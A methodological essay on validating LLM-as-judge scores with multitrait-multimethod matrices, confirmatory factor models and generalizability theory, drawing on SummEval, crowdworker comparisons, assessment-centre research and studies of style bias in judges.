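Fluency fails the test for every pair of experts. For example, expert 1's fluency scores correlate more strongly with expert 2's relevance scores (0.74) than with expert 2's fluency scores (0.53). The experts may still have shared an idea of fluency. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) analysed individual summaries instead of system averages and found that one expert's fluency scores correlated at 0.79 with the average of the other two, compared with 0.60 for relevance. Perhaps most systems write about equally well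 on average, but a few summaries contain obvious faults that every expert notices.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts, although asked to rate coherence and relevance separately, may have been rating the same underlying characteristic. The matrix gives little evidence that each expert formed a separate overall impression and scored both traits accordingly. If they had, different traits should correlate more within one expert than between experts. The average correlations are 0.47 within and 0.49 between, so the experts show no method variance by Campbell and Fiske's measure.

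The link between coherence and relevance must therefore be common to the experts. Systems that organise a summary well may also choose its content well. Alternatively, good organisation may have led all three experts to overrate the choice of content, which would be a presentation effect. The matrix can't separate these explanations.

The experts may also have influenced each other. Narayanan points out that they rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Campbell and Fiske had the same problem in their best data, ratings of trainee psychologists. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated at 0.71 with ratings by the trainees' teammates, which the staff had seen. Teammates' ratings and trainees' self-ratings, which were made separately, correlated at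 0.46. The staff's having seen the teammates' ratings was only one of several likely reasons for the difference.

The fourth criterion shows a disagreement between the SummEval experts that doesn't appear in the averages. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for this criterion that correlates one rater's set of between-trait correlations with another's. The index is 0.81 for experts 1 and 3, but −0.09 for experts 1 and 2 and 0.19 for experts 2 and 3. Expert 2's relevance ratings correlated with consistency (0.67) about as closely as with coherence, and the other two experts' did not. Each index is calculated from only six pairs of values. Marsh and colleagues also warn that raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, and that the original criteria include no significance tests.

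### Adding judges and crowdworkers

The second matrix in the 2023 paper adds G-Eval, an early judge that prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to score each trait. Newer judges may separate traits better, so the results are mainly useful as an example of what a matrix looks like when a judge separates them poorly. Scores from the GPT-4 version correlated fairly well with the experts' combined scores for the same trait (0.60 to 0.76). But its coherence scores correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency and relevance scores (0.75 for both) than with their coherence scores (0.65). Its own coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90.

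| Average correlation | Experts and GPT-4 version | Experts and GPT-3.5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, experts and judge | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Different traits, experts and judge | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Different traits, judge only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different traits, experts only | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Most of the judge's agreement with the experts depends little on which trait they are rating. When both scores are for the same trait, such as coherence, the expected correlation is only 0.05 higher for the GPT-4 version and 0.03 higher for the GPT-3.5 version. Someone who validated G-Eval one trait at a time, as is usual, would see only the first row and miss this.

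SummaQA, an older metric, uses a question-answering model to fill in blanks using the summary. It agreed slightly less with the experts' consistency scores than G-Eval did, but unlike G-Eval, it responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider it the more desirable measure of consistency.

Narayanan's November 2026 study compares the expert panel with five crowdworkers who rated the same summaries on the same traits. The judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. The study covers 1,600 individual summaries by 16 systems and uses ordinary correlations, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Xiao and colleagues' rankings of systems.

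| Trait | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other but not with the experts or the model judges. Their average scores had a reliability of about 0.83, which would have looked like good measurement in a study of the crowd alone. But the crowd and expert panels, treated as two methods, fail the first criterion for every trait. As the Qwen judges grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their agreement with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

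Campbell and Fiske list the possible conclusions when two methods don't converge: neither measures the trait, one of them doesn't, or the trait isn't a single thing. Narayanan doesn't choose between them but rules out some simple explanations for the gap between crowd and expert ratings. Summary length doesn't explain it, because the crowd's ratings barely correlate with length (−0.01 to 0.09). Overall impressions don't explain it either. The crowd's ratings of different traits correlate with each other somewhat more than the experts' do (0.54 against 0.44), but the crowd's overall scores correlate with the experts' at only 0.07.

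The crowd's scores varied with the article, but the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of their variance, no more than expected by chance. This is odd, because the summaries varied in quality. The result would look much the same if the released file had matched the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. Narayanan checked the file by reproducing published agreement figures, but this check could not detect such a mix-up, which would leave those figures unchanged.

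### A taste that every rater shares

When raters are the methods, a preference that belongs to one rater counts as method variance, but a preference that all raters share does not. Suppose several raters score responses for correctness and safety, two unrelated traits, and each score is

X = trait + 0.5 × polish + 0.5 × the rater's overall impression + error

The trait, polish and each rater's impression are independent and have a variance of 1. The error variance is 0.5, so the variance of a score is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2. The correlations are:

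| Scores | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different raters | 1 + 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Different traits, same rater | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Different traits, different raters | 0.25 | 0.125 |

This matrix easily meets the first three criteria. The gap of 0.125 between the last two rows correctly reflects the effect of individual impressions. Polish contributes just as much to the variance of a score. Without it, the variance would be 1.75 and the correlation between raters' correctness scores would be 1 / 1.75 = 0.57 instead of 0.625, so polish strengthens the apparent evidence that raters can recognise correct answers. It also produces the correlation of 0.125 in the last row, which a researcher would probably mistake for a real relationship between correctness and safety.

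The effect of polish can be even harder to detect when it changes correctness scores but not safety scores. The last row then falls to zero while raters' correctness scores still correlate at 0.625, so the matrix looks ideal.

Judges do share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts such a correlation r into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information as k judges:

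k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten judges are then equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Both results undermine the assumption that ten judges are ten methods, but neither shows that presentation causes the shared errors.

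Adding human annotators to a panel of judges makes the methods more different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses judges to rate all 2,500 model responses but treats human ratings of a sample of 300 as the main criterion, because judges may have correlated biases. The earlier experiments showed that people also respond to confidence and length, so a mixed panel can still share a bias toward polished responses.

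Choosing the responses carefully helps more. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be independent of each other. A researcher can make correctness and safety independent by writing right and wrong answers, each in a safe and an unsafe form. Any correlation between one rater's correctness scores and another's safety scores must then come from the raters. Polish might influence both of them, or both might tend to treat wrong answers as unsafe. Chen and colleagues separately edited how many cases a scientific claim covers and how firmly it is stated, two attributes that would suit this design.

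### Presentation versions as methods

The more direct remedy is to treat presentation as the method. A researcher writes each response in several versions, such as plain text, bullet points and a confident tone, and a judge scores every version for every trait. Correctness scores for the plain versions should then correlate strongly with correctness scores for the confident versions. If correctness and safety scores correlate at 0.30 when both are for the confident versions, but at 0.20 when one set is for the plain versions, the 0.10 difference is method variance. The judge should score each trait in a separate call, because otherwise its overall impression of a version will also contribute to the 0.10.

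This design has its own hidden facet. With one judge, anything peculiar to that judge's view of the content repeats in every version and looks like the trait. The invented variance components from the generalizability example show the trade-off:

| What differs between the two sets of scores | Correlation | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.65 / 0.88 = 0.74 | Content and presentation |
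| The presentation version | 0.58 / 0.81 = 0.72 | Content and the judge's particular view of it |
| Both | 0.50 / 0.81 = 0.62 | Content |

In the first row, each response has only one version, as in ordinary data. The first two correlations are almost equal but include different errors. Only the last correlation excludes both errors, so a good study would vary both judges and versions. Even then, the 0.50 for content includes any misconception that all the judges share, so a gold label is still needed to establish correctness.

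Correlations also miss part of the presentation effect. If a confident tone adds half a point to every response, the ranking stays the same, and so do all the correlations. Agreement between versions falls only when the tone raises some scores more than others, so the researcher also has to compare the versions' average scores.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related analysis on real data. It measures six personality traits of personas played by language models, using three response formats as the methods: a questionnaire in which the persona describes itself, multiple-choice scenarios, and free-form answers scored by a judge. The same trait in two formats correlated more strongly than different traits in 63% to 75% of the tests, depending on the dataset, which is better than chance.

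One of the datasets has personality ratings by an online community, which serve as an outside check. For these personas, the questionnaire correlated on average at 0.80 with the scenario choices and at 0.71 with the free-form answers, but those two formats correlated at only 0.57 and 0.52 with the community's ratings. One model produced the answers in every format, so its habits may have inflated the agreement between them. The community ratings also cover broad personality domains rather than the six specific traits, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix can't separate a persona's traits from the model's style. They also report an index that, unlike correlation, penalises differences in average and spread. It was lower than the correlation, especially for free-form answers.

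### A proposal without data

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, make the most explicit proposal to treat perturbations as methods. (A perturbation is a change, such as a paraphrase, that should leave the result alone.) Their May 2026 paper places a model's outputs as points in a space and measures how far a perturbation moves them:

observed shift = shift due to the trait + shift due to the method + error

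The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment or correlations. Its "matrix" is a grid with traits as rows, perturbations as columns and metric names in the cells, so nobody can apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to it. The paper describes its three main dimensions as orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but showing this would require a matrix of real scores.

A more basic problem is that the equation has one observed quantity and three unknowns, and the paper treats change under paraphrasing as both a trait (instability) and a method effect. Sakhawat and colleagues do offer a sensible rule for separating the two. A model that shifts under every kind of perturbation is unstable in general, while one that shifts only when the language changes has a problem with that language. Applying the rule would require scores for many models under several perturbations.

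Most of the perturbations are also poorly suited to studying ratings, because they alter the prompt, so the model writes a new response whose content may differ. Only the Judge Bias Score concerns the judge. It is the share of verdicts that change after an irrelevant edit, such as new formatting or a swap in the order of two responses. It equals one minus the stability S defined earlier, and like S it means little without a measure of sensitivity.

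Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic, formal logic and computer code from the framework because a tiny change to the text can reverse the result. Many factual errors also involve only a small change in the text. "Jupiter" and "Saturn" are similar words used in similar sentences, and a space that places the two answers close together would be poorly suited to measuring correctness.

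## How do factor models turn the matrix into trait and method shares?

Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare correlations but don't give the percentage of a score that comes from the trait. Confirmatory factor analysis estimates that percentage by treating each score as a weighted sum of latent factors. The researcher decides in advance which factors affect which scores, and software searches for the weights that best reproduce the matrix. In this section, "method" means the rater, usually a judge, except in the final part, on job selection, where it means the exercise a candidate performs. The same equations would apply if the methods were presentation versions.

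For trait i scored by method j, the equation is

X_ij = λ_ij T_i + κ_ij M_j + E_ij

T_i is the trait factor, which affects every judge's score for trait i, with loading λ. M_j is the method factor, which affects all of judge j's scores, with loading κ. E_ij is the unique part, which affects only judge j's score for trait i. If the scores and factors all have a variance of 1, and the trait factors are uncorrelated with the method factors, the trait share is λ², the method share is κ² and the unique share is 1 − λ² − κ².

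Suppose three judges score a set of responses for correctness, helpfulness and safety. Every trait loading is 0.6 and every method loading is 0.5, so the shares are 36% trait, 25% method and 39% unique. The traits correlate at 0.3 and the method factors are uncorrelated. The matrix then contains only three different correlations:

| Scores | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different judges | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.360 |
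| Different traits, same judge | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.358 |
| Different traits, different judges | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.108 |

The judges barely pass Campbell and Fiske's third criterion because two judges' correctness scores correlate only slightly more than one judge's correctness and safety scores. This happens even though traits account for more of each score than methods do. The criterion doesn't adjust for the real relationship between the traits, which contributes 0.108 to the second row.

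### Three models for the same nine scores

When three judges each rate three traits, the nine scores have 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 observed values. A model's fit to these values can be tested only if it has fewer than 45 free parameters.

The model with correlated traits and correlated methods is the equation above with every loading free. It has 33 parameters: 9 trait loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 unique variances, 3 correlations among traits and 3 among methods. Its method share is the easiest to interpret, as the part of a score that comes from a disposition the judge brings to every trait.

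The correlated-uniqueness model replaces method factors with correlations among the unique parts of each judge's scores. This adds 9 covariances, for a total of 30 parameters. Marsh (1989), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, recommended this version, which David Kenny had proposed a decade earlier. The model doesn't require each judge to have a single disposition. With four or more traits, it can accommodate a judge who links correctness with completeness for one reason and clarity with tone for another. But it provides no direct method share, because the unique variance combines the judge's influence with random error. It also assumes that different judges' influences are unrelated.

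Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, keeps method factors but uses one fewer than the number of methods. This leaves 6 method loadings and 1 correlation between method factors, so the total number of parameters falls to 28. The researcher chooses one method as the reference, and the trait is whatever that method measures, apart from random error. Each other judge's error-free score splits into a part that the reference predicts and a remainder, which is the method effect. Eid calls the predictable share "consistency" and the remaining share "method specificity".

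| Model | Parameters | Observed values left over | What counts as method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | 33 | 12 | A judge's common influence on all its scores |
| Correlated uniquenesses | 30 | 15 | Extra correlation among one judge's scores |
| Eid's model | 28 | 17 | A judge's departure from the reference |

The assumption that judges are unrelated matters most for language models, which share some tastes. Suppose the three method factors in the example correlate at 0.4. Each correlation between different judges then rises by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, to 0.46 for the same trait and 0.208 for different traits. The correlated-uniqueness model can attribute these correlations only to the traits. It therefore estimates a trait share of 46% instead of 36%, a correlation between traits of 0.208 / 0.46 = 0.45 instead of 0.30, and a method share of 0.358 − 0.208 = 15% instead of 25%. This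 bias makes judges look better at measuring the trait and worse at telling traits apart. Lance, Lambert and colleagues (2004) give the general formulas for it in *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components*.

All three models add the judge's influence to the trait's. Schmitt and Stults (1986), in *Methodology Review*, note that such models handle interactions between traits and methods poorly, and suggest direct product models as an alternative. In a simple direct product model, the correlation between two scores is the correlation between the traits times the correlation between the methods. If two judges correlate at 0.6 and two traits at 0.3, scores on the two traits correlate at 0.30 within one judge and 0.18 across judges, a gap of 0.12. If the traits correlate at 0.8, the gap is 0.32. Multiplication may describe halo better than addition does, since a judge is more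 likely to merge two criteria that already sound alike.

### Two answers from one matrix

A model can have fewer parameters than observed values and still lack a unique solution. The worked example is such a case. Write t for the trait share, m for the method share, and r_T and r_M for the correlations among traits and among methods:

t + m × r_M = 0.360

t × r_T + m = 0.358

t × r_T + m × r_M = 0.108

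These three equations have four unknowns, and infinitely many solutions reproduce every correlation exactly. One is the original set of values, t = 0.36, m = 0.25, r_T = 0.3 and r_M = 0, in which the judges are unrelated and traits outweigh methods by 36% to 25%. Another is t = 0.252, m = 0.358, r_T = 0 and r_M = 0.302, in which the traits are unrelated and methods outweigh traits by the same margin. The other solutions lie between these two. Scoring more responses wouldn't help, and freeing the loadings wouldn't either, because both solutions would still be available.

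Eid cites proofs of this problem by Kenny and Kashy in 1992 and by Grayson and Marsh in 1994. It arises whenever all the loadings on each factor are equal, and also under some less obvious conditions. Loadings in real data are rarely exactly equal, so the solution is usually unique in principle. But if they are nearly equal, small chance differences in the correlations can greatly change the shares.

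The software may then fail to converge, which means that its successive estimates never settle. It may also settle on impossible values, such as correlations above 1 or negative variances. A short calculation shows how a variance can turn negative. Suppose the unique parts of one judge's correctness scores have a covariance of 0.20 with those of its helpfulness scores and 0.20 with those of its safety scores, while the latter two have a covariance of only 0.05 with each other. If one method factor produces all three covariances, its share of the correctness score must be

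0.20 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 0.80

With a trait share of 0.36, the unique variance must be 1 − 0.36 − 0.80 = −0.16. The correlated-uniqueness model avoids this because it takes the three covariances as they are instead of deriving them from one factor. Method shares can also be negative. If all loadings are equal and the methods are uncorrelated, the method share is the second correlation in the earlier table minus the third. For the SummEval experts, whose averages are 0.47 and 0.49, it would be about −0.02.

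These failures are common. Marsh and Bailey (1991) fitted both models to 255 matrices constructed from real data and 180 from simulated data. The correlated-uniqueness model converged to proper solutions for 99% of the real-data matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, while the model with correlated methods did so for only 24% and 22%. The correlated-methods model did better with larger matrices and larger samples. Sample size is a serious constraint when comparing AI systems rather than single responses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix that compares two questionnaires across its 25 models, and 25 observations are too few to estimate 33 parameters.

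Forcing the variances to stay above zero mostly hides the problem. When Marsh did this, the estimates that had been negative moved to zero and had very large standard errors. Kenny and Kashy instead proposed making the method effects for each person add up to zero. If one judge overrates a response by a point, the others must underrate it by a total of one point. Kenny and Kashy concluded that this might be too restrictive for real data. It would also rule out, by assumption, a liking for polish that all the judges share.

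### Method factors that measure the trait

Even a solution without impossible values can assign trait variance to the wrong factors. Marsh reanalysed a study of 189 people's attitudes to the church. The traits were feelings, behaviour and beliefs, and the methods were four ways of constructing a scale. A model with only trait factors and one with only method factors each explained most of the matrix, so the data gave little basis for choosing between them. With both kinds of factor in the model, 7 of the 12 trait loadings were not statistically significant.

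Marsh then added a question about how many days a year people went to church. Attendance should mainly reflect the trait, but it correlated more with each of the four method factors than with any of the trait factors. The "method" factors apparently reflected a general attitude to the church. In the correlated-uniqueness model, all the trait loadings were significant, and attendance correlated most with the behavioural trait, as the original researcher had predicted. Attendance was self-reported, so it wasn't an ideal check.

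A researcher who studies judges can run a similar check if some of the responses have gold labels. If the labels correlate more with a judge's method factor than with the correctness factor, the method share includes some of the judge's ability to recognise right answers. Good fit doesn't rule this out. The full model fitted the church data so well that an earlier analyst had chosen it.

### Choosing a reference

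Eid's model avoids much of this trouble because it has a unique solution whenever there are at least three traits and three methods, even if all the loadings are equal. With three traits and only two methods, such as one judge and a set of gold labels, the solution is unique only if every pair of traits correlates. This conflicts with the advice to make correctness and safety independent, so a researcher who follows that advice should include a third method.

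The price of a unique solution is that all the shares depend on the reference. Take one judge from the worked example, with its trait loading of 0.6 and method loading of 0.5, and apply Eid's definitions with three different references:

| Reference | Consistency | Method specificity | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect gold label | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| A similar judge with unrelated tastes | 21% | 40% | 39% |
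| A similar judge with identical tastes | 61% | 0% | 39% |

The judge is the same in every row. When the gold label is the reference, the shares match those of the original equation. When the reference is another judge with different preferences, those preferences also count toward the first judge's method share, which rises to 40%. When the two judges have identical preferences, the model counts their shared bias as consistency.

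The data may do little to settle this choice, as Eid's main example shows. Eighty managers, their supervisors and their subordinates rated the managers' administrative ability, ability to give feedback and consideration for others. Eid preferred the managers' self-ratings as the reference because this contrasts self-reports with reports by others. That model also fitted best (p = .30), but the models with supervisors (p = .13) and subordinates (p = .10) as the reference were not rejected either. Self-ratings don't have to be accurate to serve as a reference. A supervisor's method effect in this analysis is a departure from the manager's own opinion, which may be wrong.

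Evaluations of AI responses sometimes have a better candidate for the reference method. An answer key for mathematics or a test suite for code can determine whether a response is correct regardless of its headings or tone. An expert can do nearly as well by checking the bare claims in a uniform format. An expert who marks the polished response serves only as another rater, because its presentation can affect the mark. Mistakes that the judges share matter more than random mistakes in the labels, because the model separates random error from what the reference measures.

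*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a separate paper from the essay-scoring audit, simulated this with two sets of reference labels. The second set's errors correlated at 0.5 with a bias shared by all the judges, and the task was to estimate that correlation by trusting the first set, much as one would in Eid's model.

| Correlation of the first set's errors with the judges' bias | Estimate for the second set (true value 0.5) |
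|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 |

Once the trusted labels were biased enough, the other biased labels appeared completely unbiased. Testing the model's fit may not reveal this. If the reference's only bias is one that every judge shares equally, Eid's model fits perfectly and counts the bias as trait.

Gold labels have two other limitations as a reference. First, Eid's model needs a reference score for every trait, and an answer key provides one for correctness but not for helpfulness or clarity. For those traits, the reference would have to be careful human ratings, which may reflect the raters' preferences. Second, the model assumes linear relations. Eid expects this to cause little distortion when ratings have more than three categories and aren't very skewed, but a right-or-wrong label has only two categories. Nussbeck, Eid and Lischetzke present a version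 for ordered categories in *Analysing multitrait–multimethod data with structural equation models for ordinal variables*.

Eid's model also assumes that a judge's departures from the reference follow one pattern across all the traits. A judge would violate this assumption if confident wording changed its correctness scores while apologies changed its safety scores. Eid suggests a model with several measurements for each combination of trait and method, which could separate such effects. For example, a judge might answer two differently worded questions about safety.

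### When judges are interchangeable

Some sets of raters have no natural reference. If a company assigns crowdworkers to responses at random, the first worker on one response has no particular connection to the first worker on another. Methodologists call such raters interchangeable, and raters with different roles or viewpoints, such as a manager and a supervisor, structurally different. Koch, Schultze and colleagues present a model for studies with both kinds in *A Cross-Classified CFA-MTMM Model for Structurally Different and Nonindependent Interchangeable Methods*. For interchangeable raters, it makes sense to estimate one method variance for the whole pool, as generalizability theory does, rather than a separate loading for each person.

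A panel of language models is usually a handful of named products rather than a random sample, and the models differ in how closely their scores track the trait. Sunkavalli had six judges from different companies score 499 answers to mathematics and science questions with known solutions. The judges' loadings on actual correctness ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. If the judges had been interchangeable, every pair would have had about the same covariance, and the variation between pairs would rarely have exceeded 0.064 by chance. The measured variation was 0.175. Three people who rated stories for coherence also failed this test of interchangeability.

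The natural alternative is to estimate a separate loading for each judge. Sunkavalli tried this with the same six judges and reference labels with known amounts of bias, but the solution was poorly determined and didn't recover those amounts. The result comes from a single dataset, but it resembles what Marsh and others found in psychology.

Three runs of one judge with the same settings are interchangeable, but treating them as separate methods would count the judge's preferences as trait variance. A set of judges can also change over time, as the earlier shifts between model versions showed, so the loadings for one release may not apply to the next.

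### The dispute over assessment centres

The longest-running argument over these shares concerns assessment centres, which employers use to select and promote staff. Candidates perform exercises (the methods) such as a role play or a group discussion, and after each one assessors rate them on dimensions (the traits) such as communication and leadership. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) reports that researchers have doubted for at least 70 years that the ratings measure the dimensions. In 1982 Sackett and Dreher found that factors in such ratings matched the exercises rather than the dimensions.

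In 2001 Lievens and Conway reached a more favourable conclusion from 34 matrices. Using the correlated-uniqueness model, they attributed 34% of the variance to dimensions and 34% to exercises. They chose this model partly because it gave proper, well-fitting solutions for 53% of the matrices, compared with 52% for a direct product model and 9% for the full model with correlated dimensions and correlated exercises.

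Lance and colleagues reanalysed these data, along with five more matrices, and found that exercises dominated after all. Performance in one exercise tends to correlate with performance in another, and the correlated-uniqueness model has to attribute this correlation to the dimensions, as in the example with judges who share tastes. But the full model gave admissible solutions for only two datasets, so for most of the others Lance and colleagues used a single general performance factor plus exercise factors. That model isn't neutral either, because it leaves out differences between dimensions and so can't show how large they are.

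Later studies separated more sources of variance:

| Study | General performance | Dimensions | Exercises | Dimension × exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lievens and Conway (2001) | Not separate | 34% | 34% | Not separate |
| Hoffman and colleagues (2011) | 14% | 13% | 41% | Not separate |
| Putka and Hoffman (2013) | 34% | 2% | 23% | 15% |
| Jackson and colleagues (2016) | 53% | 1% | 25% | 9% |
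| Jackson and colleagues (2022) | 36% | 1% | 36% | 2% |

*Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) used a factor model with a few broad dimensions. The other three studies used generalizability theory: *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects* (Putka and Hoffman, 2013), *Everything that you have ever been told about assessment center ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2016), and *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022). The 2016 study analysed ratings of 698 candidates and estimated the contribution of dimensions at no more than 1.11%.

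The dimension share drops from 34% to 1% partly because "dimensions" means different things in the two analyses. In the first, a candidate who is good at everything scores high on all the dimension factors. In the second, that candidate's advantage counts as general performance, and only a particular strength in, say, communication counts as a dimension effect. Suppose dimension factors account for 36% of the variance and correlate at 0.9. Then 0.9 × 36% = 32.4% is general and 3.6% is specific to a dimension. A 36% trait share for correctness could likewise consist mostly of a general opinion of the response.

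Factor models also merge effects that the later studies separated. Dewberry notes that they can't isolate the three-way combination of candidate, dimension and exercise, and that including each assessor would require an impractical number of factors. Putka and Hoffman add that the scores in most of these matrices are averaged across assessors or come from a single assessor, so the analysis can't separate what assessors agree on from what they don't. The unique part of a score has the same ambiguity when each judge gives one score for each trait.

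Averaging changes the shares even when the model stays the same. Suppose the worked example describes three dimensions rated in three exercises. Averaging over exercises shrinks the exercise and unique parts but leaves the dimension part intact, while averaging over dimensions within one exercise leaves the exercise part intact. The rounded shares are:

| Score | Dimensions | Exercises | Unique |
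|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| One dimension, averaged over three exercises | 63% | 15% | 23% |
| One exercise, averaged over three dimensions | 34% | 44% | 23% |
| Average of all nine ratings | 60% | 26% | 14% |

In the table of assessment-centre studies, the three generalizability studies report shares for dimension scores averaged over exercises, while the factor models analyse single ratings. In the 2016 study, general performance has a 53% share and exercises have 25%. If each dimension score averaged three exercises, the exercise component of a single rating would be three times as large, and exercises would outweigh general performance by 75 to 53.

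Reliability also depends on which differences between candidates are counted as true. The 2022 study covered 2,917 candidates for promotion in the British police. Jackson and colleagues found an average reliability of .38 when they counted only general performance and dimensions, and .91 when they counted general performance and exercises. Adding dimensions to the second definition made no appreciable difference.

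Those two figures reflect a disagreement about the purpose of the ratings. If an employer wants to know how well someone communicates in any situation, variation between exercises is error. Others regard each exercise as a sample of the job, so a candidate who does well in presentations but badly in role plays has shown a real difference in performance. Whether length should count in a rating of helpfulness also depends on the rating's purpose, which can't be decided by fitting a factor model.

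The latest and broadest analysis gives reason not to apply one study's shares to another. *What do assessment center ratings reflect?* (Ingold, Heimann and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 samples with 4,963 candidates. General performance and exercise effects were again the largest components, but the size of every reliable component varied substantially across samples, and averaging the ratings into broader scores reduced this variation only slightly.

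## Does one overall impression drive the separate scores, and can a bifactor model measure it?

Some candidates in assessment centres do well or badly on everything, which the later studies called general performance. An AI response can also score high or low on everything. If it scores high, it may be good in every respect, or the rater may like it and score it higher on everything as a result. The second possibility is halo, so in this section "method" means the rater's overall impression. Presentation matters here mainly because it can help create that impression.

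### Five criteria and a verdict in one reply

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first gave a verdict on each of five criteria and then an overall verdict, all in one reply. These are the correlations between each criterion and the overall score, averaged over four judges:

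| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlations appear to compare whole models, each with one score per criterion for the entire benchmark. Averaging over many questions can turn a weak correlation on single questions into a nearly perfect one between models. Suppose that differences between models make up 10% of the variance in a judge's verdicts on style and on overall quality, that these differences are the same for both, and that the rest of the variance is unrelated. On single questions, the two verdicts correlate at 0.10. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks the unrelated part to 0.9 / 500 = 0.0018, and the correlation rises to 0.1 / 0.1018 = 0.98. The correlations may also be high because the models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model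 from 2022 whose answers probably fail on most criteria at once.

An appendix to the paper analyses 12,000 unaveraged judgments by GPT-4o. The published loadings imply that correctness, completeness and style correlate at 0.81 to 0.90 across answers. Safety correlates with correctness at only about 0.18, and conciseness correlates negatively with completeness and style. An impression that affected every score should have affected safety too. But the safety verdicts may have varied very little, since most of the questions are about subjects like programming and mathematics, and GPT-4o was instructed to call a tie when in doubt.

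Feuer and colleagues also edited one model's answers and rescored them. Making the answers sarcastic lowered the model's overall score by 96% and compressing them lowered it by 63%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. This experiment is better evidence than the correlations that style affects the verdict, because the researchers made the changes themselves. The comparison with factual errors is less fair, because in the published example the sarcasm runs through the whole answer, while the error is one bad piece of advice in a long list. The instructions for compression also included removing "helpful tips", which many people would call content.

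A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied the same five criteria to the same benchmark with a partly different set of judges. Averaged over four judges, the rank correlations exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They then tested how well a judge's five scores for an answer predicted its overall verdict on that answer, using a regression that allowed for curved relationships and interactions:

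| Judge | Variance in the verdict that the five criteria explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

If one impression produced all six scores, the other five should predict the verdict well. For DeepSeek they barely predict it, possibly in part because the researchers counted unreadable scores as "no preference". These made up 13% to 17% of its scores when it ran without reasoning.

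The very high correlations and the poor predictions are compatible if the correlations again compare models' averages. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance once the benchmark's usual procedure had reduced the verdicts to one rating per model, which supports this explanation. Feuer and colleagues object that the procedure hides the judges' inconsistency, and it does, but much of that inconsistency may be noise that averaging is supposed to remove.

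### Other reasons for the scores to agree

Even the correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between single judgments don't establish halo. Models that are better in one way tend to be better in others, and the criteria overlap. In both studies, the judge's instructions define correctness to include having no typos and following any instructions about style and formatting. They also state that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and repeat this under conciseness. A judge that followed these definitions exactly would produce correlated scores.

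Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style each in isolation. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that scoring everything at once had not caused the problem. This result makes it less likely that the judge was just carrying its verdict from one score to the next within a reply. It doesn't rule out halo, because a judge can form the same favourable impression each time it reads an answer.

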